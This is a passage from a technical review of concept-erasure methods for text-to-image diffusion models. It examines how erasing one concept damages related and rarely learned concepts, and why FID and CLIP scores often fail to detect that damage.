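4. A model that can interpret images answers the remaining questions. The score is the average credit for correct answers, adjusted for the model's confidence.

Gecko's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.43 to 0.59, depending on the prompts and the rating method, when Gemini Flash answered the questions. CLIP's correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. Amara and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 to write and answer the questions, and they describe the score as the average of correct answers.

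They applied Gecko to 6,246 images and prompts covering the targets cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh. For concepts the edits should have left intact, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 after UCE, 68.6 after AdvUnlearn and 67.9 after MACE. All three drops were statistically significant.

These drops are fairly small, probably because an image can lose its main subject and still match most of the details in the prompt. In one example, MACE had erased "cat" and the prompt was for a tiger in a mountain landscape. The image had no tiger but still matched other parts of the prompt.

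Losses were larger on questions about whether an object was present. For visually similar objects, the base model scored 89.0 percent on these questions, compared with 83.1 percent for AdvUnlearn, 80.3 percent for UCE and 67.1 percent for MACE. UCE did worse than AdvUnlearn here, although its overall Gecko score was better. The three edits ranked in the same order in CLIP's results for the neighbours of "cat" and "goat".

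### What the human raters saw

Amara and colleagues recruited 11 people from their own institution to check these results. Each person compared 50 pairs of images, with one image from the base model and one from a model edited with UCE. The images showed concepts that the edit should have preserved, and the order within each pair was random. The raters chose which image had better overall quality, which had less noticeable distortion and which matched the text better. They could also answer "neutral".

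The raters preferred the base model's images for quality and found them less distorted. They also favoured the base model for matching the text, but by a smaller margin and with many neutral answers. These ratings fit the automatic results, in which UCE usually kept the right subject but drew it less well. They are also the best evidence that people can see the defects and that the defects are not just an artifact of RAHF.

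Nine other people then compared the base model with AdvUnlearn, and most of them preferred the base model on all three questions. The paper reports 1,485 responses, although nine people answering three questions about 50 pairs would give 1,350.

The study has other limits. Both groups were small, the first came entirely from the team's institution, and nobody rated images from ESD, MACE or Receler. Choosing the better of two images doesn't show how serious a defect is. Wiles and colleagues found that raters agreed less when comparing two images than when judging the details of one. The human study therefore supports the direction of the automatic results more strongly than it supports their size.

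### Attempted repairs

Amara and colleagues tried adding related concepts, such as tigers and panthers when erasing "cat", to the list of concepts that an edit protects (its protected set). These concepts survived better and looked better, but their images still had more defects than before the edit. Adding unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, didn't prevent the defects.

As the team protected more related concepts, the cat began to reappear. For closed-form methods such as UCE, linear algebra suggests a reason. Suppose that a weighted sum of the protected concepts' embeddings $e_j$ comes close to the embedding for "cat", with weights $a_j$. If the new matrix $W'$ treats every protected concept as the old matrix $W$ did, then:

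$$W'e_{\mathrm{cat}}\approx\sum_j a_jW'e_j\approx\sum_j a_jWe_j\approx We_{\mathrm{cat}}$$

The new matrix then produces nearly the same output for "cat" as the old one, which undoes the erasure. A longer list of similar animals makes such a match more likely. Amara and colleagues illustrate the trade-off only with example images, so its size is unknown.

Choosing a specific replacement for the target, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, didn't consistently help. Erasing a target together with its synonyms worked better. For visually similar objects, this gave an average defect score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 for erasing the target alone and 71.4 for erasing it with unrelated targets.

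Newer methods have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In tests on cartoon characters, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* preserved other concepts better than an earlier method when it erased several characters at once, but it removed Mickey Mouse less completely. *HOSE* (2026) reports that erasing "tench", a kind of fish, reduced recognition of unrelated classes. It also warns that removing concepts such as "cassette player" can blur images and distort textures.

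### FID in a similar test

Amara and colleagues didn't compute FID or an average CLIP score, so their study shows that the damage exists but not whether the standard scores would have missed it.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the same 2025 conference as EraseBench, provides some of the missing evidence. It applies seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 33 targets that include celebrities, artists, cartoon characters and three kinds of unsafe content.

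To find neighbouring concepts, Moon and colleagues took the 100 words from a dictionary database that CLIP rated closest to each target. Each model generated ten images per word, and a model that can interpret images checked whether the word's subject appeared. The researchers also computed FID on 30,000 COCO captions, once against real photographs and once against the base model's images.

The table shows the averages for ten celebrities. Selective Amnesia, the only method not introduced earlier, adapts techniques for training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones.

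| Model | FID against photographs | FID against base model | Neighbouring words retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.20 | 0 | 48.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 13.92 | 3.74 | 42.9% |
| SLD | 15.75 | 4.14 | 37.8% |
| UCE | 13.71 | 3.55 | 37.1% |
| MACE | 12.98 | 3.92 | 24.1% |
| Receler | 13.92 | 3.73 | 23.0% |
| ESD | 14.00 | 4.17 | 20.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 23.65 | 19.55 | 9.9% |

Concept Ablation and Receler had almost identical FIDs, whether the reference images were photographs or the base model's own output, but Receler retained only about half as many of the neighbouring words. MACE improved FID against photographs even though retention fell by half. That false improvement disappeared when the base model's images were the reference. FID did detect the much greater damage from Selective Amnesia.

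Such damage can reach far beyond the erased concept. After Receler erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, FID against photographs rose only from 13.20 to 13.27. But the share of banana images that showed a banana fell from 80 to 10 percent, and the share for lemons fell from 90 to 10 percent. Each percentage comes from only ten images, so only large differences like these mean much. MACE still produced some bananas, but in the wrong colour.

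FID was more informative when averaged over all four categories of target. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between better FID against photographs and higher retention was 0.68 for these averages, compared with 0.29 for celebrities alone. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that scores an image together with its prompt, did better on the same COCO captions, with correlations of 0.89 overall and 0.86 for celebrities. Seven methods are too few for precise comparisons, but here again a score that uses the prompts tracked the damage more closely than FID did.

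HUB and EraseBench agree that UCE preserves neighbours relatively well and that Receler damages many of them. MACE looks worse in HUB than in EMMA, where similar celebrities survived its edits. The choice of neighbours may explain this, since HUB's list for Taylor Swift includes general words such as "rapper" as well as famous people. HUB's image checker was correct about 83 percent of the time in tests on cartoon characters and artistic styles. Errors at that rate could affect small differences between methods, but they are unlikely to explain why Receler retained half as much as Concept Ablation.

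## Erasing "horse": why related concepts suffer most

Erasing "horse" from Stable Diffusion is more likely to damage its images of donkeys than its images of cacti. EMMA, EraseBench and HUB all found that erasure damages related concepts most, but benchmark results alone can't explain why. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that the model represents related concepts in overlapping ways, so an edit that reliably removes one has to disturb the others. They state this as a theorem and test it with 13 erasure methods, nine of which change the model's weights and four of which act during generation.

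### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues examine the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser, halfway through the 50 steps that produce an image. They average this output over all locations in the image to get one vector per prompt $p$, called the prompt's activation $\Phi_\theta(p)$, where $\theta$ denotes the base model's weights.

The activations of all prompts that produce a horse form a cloud of points, the *activation region* of "horse". For any concept $c$, the region is:

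$$R_c=\{\Phi_\theta(p)\;:\;\text{the image generated from } p \text{ shows } c\}$$

To give the cloud a volume, they thicken it by adding every point within a small distance $\rho$, and write the result $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The *entanglement coefficient* $\kappa$ is the share of the target's thickened region that also belongs to some other concept. With $u$ for the target:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

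The target shares none of its region with other concepts when $\kappa$ is 0, and all of it when $\kappa$ is 1.

These volumes are impossible to compute directly, so the team estimates $\kappa$ from samples:

1. Take 50 prompt templates and fill in the target, ten plausible relatives and three unrelated concepts. This gives 50 activations per concept.
2. Keep as neighbours the relatives whose average activation is close enough to the target's.
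3. Count how many of the target's activations have a neighbour's activation nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the median distance between two of the target's own activations.

The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The neighbours of "horse" are pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule. "Mare" alone covers 78 percent of the horse activations. Each of the six neighbours of "castle", including palace and fortress, covers only 5 to 12 percent of the castle activations.

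The values depend on the step and layer at which the team measures them. Castle's $\kappa$ is 0.77 at step 10 but 0.27 at step 25, and it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the targets is more stable, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on it.

### The theorem

The theorem uses three more quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Perfect erasure means $\varepsilon=0$.
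- $\gamma$ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts, averaged over prompts for every concept except the target. If the edit leaves the other concepts entirely alone, the average movement is 0.
- $L$ describes how sensitive the image is to the activation. If an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the image shows the target changes by at most $L\times d$.

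The theorem states that:

$$\gamma\;\geq\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse, with a probability that the proof takes to be 1. After the edit the probability is at most $\varepsilon$. A drop of $1-\varepsilon$ requires the activation to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Some prompts for other concepts, such as donkeys, have activations in the part of the horse region that the two concepts share. The edit moves these activations by at least the same distance.
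3. If at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the shared part, the average movement over all of them is at least $\kappa$ times that distance.

For example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the team's estimate of $L=0.174$, activations in the horse region have to move by at least $0.95/0.174\approx5.5$. With $\kappa=0.81$, the average movement for other concepts is at least 4.4. For castle, with $\kappa=0.27$, it is at least 1.5. Whenever $\kappa$ is above zero, an edit can't erase the target perfectly without disturbing at least one other concept.

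### How well the assumptions hold

Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ from pairs of prompts in the base model. They replaced the concept or changed the scene, then compared how far the activation moved with how much the chance of seeing the original concept changed. No pair gave a value above 0.174. But the proof compares the same prompt before and after an edit, and they didn't estimate $L$ for that case. An edit can also change the image through parts of the network that bypass the measured layer. One generation-time method removed castles from 98 percent of images without measurably moving the activations at another layer they examined.

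The minimum movement in step 1 has better support. Six methods for erasing "horse" moved the activations of horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units, more than the 5.5 in the example. All six moved the activations of pony, donkey and deer prompts further than those of castle and car prompts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely associated with the target, moved activations by 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for the related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated concepts.

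Step 2 is less secure because it assumes the movement depends only on where an activation starts, but an edit can also respond to the words of the prompt. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that uses the prompt's CLIP embedding to generate separate weight changes for each prompt. For concepts that should survive, the network learns to generate changes close to zero. "Horse" and "donkey" could therefore start from almost the same activation and still be treated differently.

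The results suggest that this helps. One test used five groups of similar classes, such as dogs, cats and boats, and erased two classes from each group while aiming to keep the other three. A classifier recognised 83.3 percent of the classes meant to be kept after UnHype and 5.6 percent after UCE. But because UnHype depends on similarities between texts, erasing nudity also altered the images for prompts about nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats.

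Step 3 has the most serious gap. It uses $\kappa$, the share of the horse region that other concepts cover, where the proof requires the share of prompts for other concepts that land in that region. Suppose there are 1,000 other concepts and only seven overlap with "horse". Then at most 0.7 percent of the prompts can land in the horse region, even though $\kappa$ is still 0.81.

Wang and colleagues state this step as an additional assumption in their appendix but don't test it, and their measurements fit it poorly. STEREO, an adversarial method, moved unrelated concepts by 2.1 units and related animals by about 9.0. For the average over all other concepts to reach 4.4, about a third of them would have to be as close to "horse" as a donkey is. A larger $L$ would remove the conflict but weaken the bound.

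The argument is more convincing if it covers only neighbours, since many of their prompts probably land in the shared region. Even then, the theorem is about movement inside the model, not damage to images. When ESD and STEREO erased "dog", they moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by similar distances (235 and 257 units at a later layer, on a different scale). Yet the model kept 93.5 percent of the neighbours after ESD and 1.8 percent after STEREO. The theorem gives a reason to expect damage among neighbours, but only an experiment can show how much.

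### Neighbours compared with controls

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They generated 50 images for each neighbouring concept and 50 for each of three control concepts, chosen from cactus, jellyfish, melon and police car. CLIP picked the best label for each image from a list of 65. The team divided each concept's recognition rate by the base model's rate for the same concept, so 100 percent means no loss.

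CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser) adds small gates to the model and trains them to leave other concepts unchanged. RECE makes the same kind of closed-form edit as UCE, but also looks for embeddings that bring the target concept back and removes their effect. STEREO searches for such embeddings too, then trains the model against all of them together.

| Method | Target no longer recognised | Neighbours kept | Controls kept |
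|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

Every method kept more controls than neighbours. CPE and AdvUnlearn left the controls almost untouched but lost more than a quarter of the neighbours. UCE kept the most neighbours, but the target was still recognisable in about a fifth of the images generated from prompts for it. Erased concepts can also return when a prompt suggests them without naming them.

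Methods that removed their targets more thoroughly generally kept fewer neighbours (across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the first and second columns is −0.72). But CPE and STEREO removed their targets about equally well, and CPE kept four times as many neighbours, so the overlap between concepts can't account for all of STEREO's damage. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) attributes such damage to training for resistance to attacks without also protecting related concepts.

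Relying on CLIP to classify the images limits these results. Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 images of the five targets, and it classified 97 percent correctly. But that test only involved telling dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles apart, which is much easier than telling a mule from a donkey. The images also came from the base model, and a classifier may do worse on an edited model's output. CLIP's labels also don't reveal defects in a recognisable animal, such as those human raters noticed after "cat" was erased.

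### Whether damage grows with overlap

The theorem predicts that erasing a target with a higher $\kappa$ causes more collateral damage. The next table shows the share of neighbours kept for each target, with STEREO's controls in the last column.

| Target | $\kappa$ | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | STEREO, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 87.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
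| Horse | 0.81 | 81.1% | 71.4% | 14.7% | 27.0% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 58.0% | 67.4% | 13.8% | 77.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 93.5% | 63.1% | 1.8% | 64.0% |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn follow the prediction exactly, with fewer neighbours surviving at each higher value of $\kappa$. ESD doesn't follow it at all, and kept the most neighbours for "dog". This may be because ESD removed its targets less thoroughly and less evenly, so its results compare edits of different strengths. STEREO's damage sometimes spread beyond the neighbours. After it erased "horse", only 27 percent of the controls survived.

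The first five targets were a small sample, and four of them were animals with similar values of $\kappa$, so the team tested four methods on five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) with values from 0.37 to 0.83. The average share of neighbours kept fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. Across all ten targets, STEREO's results show a rank correlation of −0.81 between $\kappa$ and the share kept, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

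Part of the trend from castle to dog may come from the growing share of neighbours that belong to the target concept. Castle's neighbours are mostly other kinds of building. Horse's neighbours include mares, stallions and foals, which are horses, and donkeys, zebras and mules, which are not. All five of dog's neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs. A developer who erases "dog" probably wants them gone too, so STEREO's 1.8 percent may largely reflect successful erasure.

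That can't explain everything. The neighbours of "snake", "fish", "tree" and "car" are all subtypes of those targets, yet STEREO kept 16 to 27 percent of them. All four targets have a lower $\kappa$ than "dog". The team's example images also give some evidence of damage to true neighbours, which are not subtypes of the target. After erasing "horse", STEREO ruins a donkey, while ESD preserves it.

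Wang and colleagues also tested the theorem more directly, by measuring how far each edit moved the activations of neighbouring concepts. STEREO moved them by 76 units for castle and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. At the layer where this movement was measured, $\kappa$ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, so the theorem would predict about equal movement, but the neighbours of "cat" moved three times as far. The movement looks proportional to $\kappa$, as in the theorem, when compared with the values from an earlier layer, where the animals' $\kappa$ is about three times castle's.

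Developers can estimate $\kappa$ before making any edit, so it can serve as a warning. In the detailed results for ten targets, only castle and snake, which have the lowest $\kappa$ values, allowed more than 90 percent of the target to be removed while more than 80 percent of its neighbours were kept. All ten are physical objects, plants or animals. Nobody has shown that $\kappa$ predicts damage from erasing nudity, artists' styles or real people, which are the edits developers most often want.

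### SDXL and FLUX

The team repeated part of the experiment on two newer models, using only ESD and three targets for each model. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has cross-attention layers like those of version 1.4, so $\kappa$ can be estimated the same way.

| Model | Target | $\kappa$ | Target no longer recognised | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| SDXL | Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
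| SDXL | Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |
| FLUX | Cat | no usable estimate | 83% | 37.8% |
| FLUX | Castle | no usable estimate | 85% | 40.5% |
| FLUX | Dog | no usable estimate | 78% | 35.6% |

On SDXL, damage rose with $\kappa$, and the target whose neighbours were hardest to preserve was also the hardest to erase. The $\kappa$ for "castle" is far higher on SDXL than on version 1.4, so developers would have to estimate $\kappa$ again for each new model.

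On FLUX, ESD destroyed most of the neighbours while 95.3 to 98.9 percent of the controls survived. This is the widest such gap for ESD on any of the three models. But the result doesn't test the theorem, because FLUX processes text and image together in the same attention layers, and a substitute measure of $\kappa$ came out near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

FLUX isn't necessarily more fragile than the older models, because the team used a different version of ESD for each model, with different settings. The FLUX version trained for 500 steps instead of 200 and changed about a billion weights. The result does suggest that this kind of damage can occur without overlap in the text encoder. The team found no overlap between any of five targets and their neighbours in FLUX's T5 encoder, which supplies much of the model's information about the prompt.

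### What an average over general prompts would show

Wang and colleagues report neither FID nor average CLIP scores, in the paper or its appendices, so we can only infer how the two scores would have responded. Most prompts in a general test set have little to do with any one erased concept and resemble the controls more than the neighbours. If one prompt in a hundred asked for a neighbour and the rest behaved like controls, CPE would keep 99.3 percent of concepts overall, UCE 99.2 and AdvUnlearn 99.1. These averages are nearly identical, although UCE kept 88.6 percent of the neighbours and the other two about 72. STEREO would keep only 70.3 percent overall, so a general average would probably reveal the damage.

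COCO contains many horses, dogs, cats and bears, so successfully erasing any of them would itself worsen the scores on COCO. COCO captions also describe whole scenes, while the controls test one simple object at a time, so AdvUnlearn's near-perfect result on the controls doesn't rule out the kind of compositional damage it caused when it removed nudity.

The closest published scores for these methods come from edits that removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a comparison by Wójcik and colleagues, CPE had an FID of 13.89 and a CLIP score of 31.19 on COCO, almost the same as the base model's 14.10 and 31.34. STEREO scored 15.70 and 30.23, and AdvUnlearn did worse on both, with 17.18 and 28.14. But when the erased concepts were objects, AdvUnlearn preserved far more related concepts than STEREO did. This reversal suggests but doesn't prove that the scores fail to reflect damage to related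 concepts, because the two sets of results come from erasing different things.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Text Prompts*. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5, computed both scores on 10,000 COCO prompts and checked whether the model could still draw phones, cameras and umbrellas. None of these is a kind of gun, which avoids the problem with labradors. Co-Erasing and the team's own method, TICoE, both train on pictures of the target as well as its name.

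| Model | FID | CLIP score | Phones | Cameras | Umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| TICoE | 30.86 | 30.4 | 95.9% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 31.2 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| FMN | 34.46 | 31.0 | 91.8% | 85.7% | 92.6% |
| SPM | 33.43 | 31.0 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| ESD | 31.76 | 30.2 | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 30.4 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |

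TICoE and Co-Erasing have the same CLIP score, but TICoE kept more than twice as many cameras. UCE and Co-Erasing have nearly the same FID but differ just as much on cameras. ESD has the second-best FID but the second-worst result for both phones and cameras. Across the six edits, each score has a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the average share of the three objects kept, though six edits are too few to estimate this correlation well. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 60 camera images, but a gap between 40 and 87 percent is much too large to be sampling error.

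Li and colleagues conclude that the COCO scores mainly reflect general usability, because most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased one. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) notes that an earlier paper reported FID only for nudity, not for objects or styles, because FID on general prompts usually changes little from one erased concept to another. Its own results on FLUX fit this description. The base model's FID was 21.32, and an earlier method, EraseAnything, scored 21.75 after erasing nudity, 23.41 after Van Gogh and 23.86 after "church".

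## Obscure people, dog breeds and other rare concepts

Horses, cats and castles appear often in the pictures used to train image generators, but most concepts are rare. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts occur in five large training collections and found that over two-thirds occurred at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the collections. A model may learn rare concepts poorly, so an edit aimed at something else could plausibly damage them more easily than common ones. The evidence for this is thin, partly because most benchmarks exclude rare concepts.

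### Training frequency and what a model can draw

The same paper found that performance rises with the logarithm of frequency, so going from 100 training images of a concept to 1,000 improves performance about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This held both for CLIP models, which recognise concepts, and for image generators. On 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion models often drew such concepts wrongly and couldn't draw an ocarina at all.

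*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training images a model needs to imitate a person or an artist's style. Verma and colleagues counted the images of each person or style in the training data, generated 1,000 new ones and measured the resemblance. Resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Van Gogh has about 213,000. A safety edit probably won't harm a model's likeness of someone with 50 photographs in the training data, because the model never learned one. People just above the threshold may be the most at risk, but Verma and colleagues didn't study edited models.

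No published study appears to have tested directly whether concepts that are rarer in an image generator's training data are damaged more when a developer erases another concept. The closest, *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), tested language models and examined the knowledge being erased. It found that more frequent knowledge is harder to remove, but this doesn't establish what happens to rare knowledge that should survive. For image generators, the available evidence uses two substitutes for frequency, a person's fame and how well the base model draws a concept.

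### Erasing 300 people, breeds and scenes in turn

The evidence on fame comes from *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), which used three methods to erase 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each edit removed one concept with one method, producing 900 edited models. Each model then generated four images of every member of the erased concept's group, for a total of 360,000 images.

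The three methods are UCE, SPARE and MUNBa. SPARE trains the model to draw something else in place of the target, in this case a child for a person, a cat for a dog breed and the moon for a scene. The team chose these distant replacements partly to make side effects easier to see, so SPARE's damage may be greater than in ordinary use. MUNBa treats removal and preservation as two sides in a bargaining problem. It did by far the most collateral damage, and a few of its edited models produced only noise.

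For each group and method, the results form a 100-by-100 matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average drop in CLIP similarity for the four images of entity $j$ after the team erased entity $i$. A large value means erasing $i$ damaged $j$. The average of a row shows how much harm one erasure caused, and the average of a column shows how much harm one entity received. The diagonal shows how well each erasure worked. The team built similar matrices from four other measures, including structural similarity, which compares the layout and contrast of two images region by region.

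A single row of results can show severe damage to an obscure concept. After UCE erased "giant schnauzer", the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres lost more CLIP similarity than the giant schnauzer did. The model still drew a large dog, but without the giant schnauzer's distinguishing features, such as its long beard.

### Similarity as a predictor of harm

The four breeds harmed most in that example were the four most similar to the giant schnauzer. If this pattern held generally, a developer could predict damage to rare concepts without generating any images of them after the edit. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested four measures of similarity, based on names, images, activations inside the denoiser and shared attributes. None predicted harm well across all groups and methods. One of the clearer relationships, for scenes edited with SPARE, had a correlation of −0.278, which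 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in harm. A regression that combined several measures did no better.

Similarity was more useful for identifying the single entity most at risk. For scenes under SPARE, the scene most similar to the target was among the five most harmed in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. Similarity was much less useful for predicting harm to the remaining scenes. After the team replaced "indoor ice skating rink" with the moon, images of a boxing ring were harmed more than those of a waterfall or an oil refinery, although both were more similar to the rink by the team's measure.

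*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) found a more regular pattern when it tested its own method on dog breeds, flowers and birds. Retention rose steadily from the class most similar to the target to the tenth most similar. Benitez Pereira and colleagues object that this study used at most four targets, chosen on the assumption that only similar concepts are harmed. The two findings are compatible, because an average over ranks can show a clear trend even when individual pairs vary widely. The *I-CARE* groups also contain no control as distant from its target as a cactus is from a horse, and a narrow range of similarity weakens any correlation. Wang and colleagues found that the overlap coefficient κ is related to harm, but κ describes a target as a whole, so it can't identify which rare concept will be harmed.

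The harm also depended on which images the developer used to preserve the rest of the model. In a small experiment, the team erased "football field" with SPARE three times, changing only those images. The table shows the drop in CLIP similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Scene | Usual mix of images | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | 9.9 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
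| Indoor basketball court | 12.4 | 0.1 | 15.5 |
| Indoor tennis court | 6.3 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Rainforest | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The basketball court degraded more than the target when the images to preserve were the usual mix, but it barely changed when they were all sports scenes. This result covers only one target and one method, but the differences are very large. Rare concepts may be at a disadvantage because a developer is unlikely to think of including them among the images to preserve.

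### Mixed evidence on fame

Benitez Pereira and colleagues measured fame with a popularity index derived from visits to Wikipedia pages. They chose the 100 people so that artists, athletes and politicians were spread across four levels of fame. Even the least famous come from a database of biographies of globally famous people, so the study compares very famous people with somewhat famous ones. Fame is also only a rough guide to how many photographs of a person the training data contains.

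SPARE did significantly more harm to more famous people on one measure, the largest structural change in a person's images after any of the edits. This is the opposite of what we would expect if obscurity made people vulnerable. However, the team examined 147 combinations of measure and method for each attribute, so chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5 percent threshold. One caption also describes this kind of maximum as covering all 100 edits, which would include the person's own erasure. If so, some of the "harm" may be successful removal.

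A mistake in the experiment directly affects this finding. The images from before and after an edit should have started from the same random noise, so that any difference came from the edit, but those of people and scenes started from different noise. The team noticed too late to regenerate all the images, which take a long time to produce, so they redid only the dog breeds. They acknowledge that the error made the results noisier, especially for structural similarity and a pixel-by-pixel measure.

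The error could bias the comparison between famous and obscure people as well as make it noisier. Two images of the same person generated from different starting noise will differ in layout even if the edit changed nothing. If the base model draws famous people in more varied poses and settings, every edit would appear to change the structure of their images more. Comparing the base model's images of each person with one another would show how much of the effect this explains. The corrected data can't settle this because the popularity index applies only to people.

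The team also compared average image features between groups, such as politicians and people at the lowest level of fame, before and after each edit. Under SPARE, the associations between groups weakened more when they involved less famous people. This measure averages features over several images, so the mismatched noise should affect it less. But a weaker association shows only that the images of two groups became less alike, not that the model draws a particular person less well.

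These results don't establish that fame protects people or exposes them. A better test would count each person's training images, as Verma and colleagues did, and compare the counts with the harm in each column of the matrix, using matched starting noise.

### Concepts the base model already draws badly

The closest evidence that weakly learned concepts are fragile comes from Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They chose 25 kinds of object from ImageNet, erased them one at a time from Stable Diffusion and generated 500 images of each object with every edited model. An image passed if the correct label was among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions.

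Most of the damage was to concepts close to the erased one. However, the model got worse at drawing the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells) and the oboe whatever the team erased, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh's style and nudity. The base model had drawn these two objects successfully only about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the others. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts affected this way were the bell cote and the projector, which that model also drew poorly.

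Part of this pattern may come from scoring each image as a pass or a fail. Suppose that a classifier's confidence follows a bell curve across images, and that an edit lowers it by 0.3 standard deviations for every concept. A concept that passed 99 percent of the time would then pass 98 percent of the time, while one that passed 60 percent of the time would fall to 48 percent. A larger drop for oboes therefore matters to someone who wants a picture of one, but it doesn't prove that the edit changed the model's representation of oboes more than its representation of common concepts.

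Bui and colleagues didn't measure how often these objects occur in the training data. A model can also draw an object badly because the object is intricate or its name is ambiguous. The result covers only two such concepts per model, so it is a good reason to test more of them but doesn't establish a general rule.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks exclude concepts that image generators draw poorly, as Amara and colleagues did for EraseBench. For EMMA, Wei and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 2,300 celebrities that a face classifier can recognize. They then removed those whom Stable Diffusion couldn't generate reliably and selected 50 of the rest, balancing gender and ethnicity.

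Newer papers on erasure methods make similar choices. *ForceForget* (2026) tests retention on 110 celebrities from the list used for MACE, and reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws highly recognisable images of them. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) uses groups of similar objects and the styles of 50 artists, all of which the model can reliably generate. Even *I-CARE* requires the base model to draw all entities equally well.

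This filtering makes sense because an evaluator can't measure the loss of an ability the model never had. But it also removes concepts like the oboe, which the model draws correctly more than half the time, so the published retention rates describe concepts the model knows well. If weakly learned concepts are easier to lose, those rates overstate how much the model as a whole retains.

### Why rare concepts are hard to audit

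An audit needs many more images when the original model rarely succeeds at drawing a concept. Suppose an edit makes the model lose a quarter of its successful images of a concept. The table shows roughly how many images an evaluator would need from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss with a standard significance test.

| Success rate before the edit | After the edit | Images needed from each model |
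|---|---|---|
| 96% | 72% | 33 |
| 40% | 30% | 350 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |

EMMA's 30 images per prompt are nearly enough for a single concept in the first row but far too few for one in the second. This problem occurs in its own logo results, where the base model drew the requested logo only about 40 percent of the time. Averaging over many concepts helps, but the average doesn't show which of them suffered.

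Testing a rare concept also requires a way to recognise it in the images. EMMA's face classifier can't identify anyone outside its 2,300 celebrities. CLIP accepts any name as a label, but it is less accurate for rare concepts, and it may make the same errors as the generator because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder. Recognising an obscure person reliably may require reference photographs and a face-matching model. Verma and colleagues used such a model, with up to ten reference images per person, to find people in the training data.

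An average over COCO captions avoids these difficulties only by giving rare concepts almost no weight. Take the indoor basketball court, whose CLIP similarity fell by 12.4 points after the erasure of "football field". Suppose that three of 30,000 captions describe such a court and that the edit affects no other image. The average CLIP score then falls by:

$$\frac{3\times12.4}{30{,}000}\approx0.0012\ \text{points}$$

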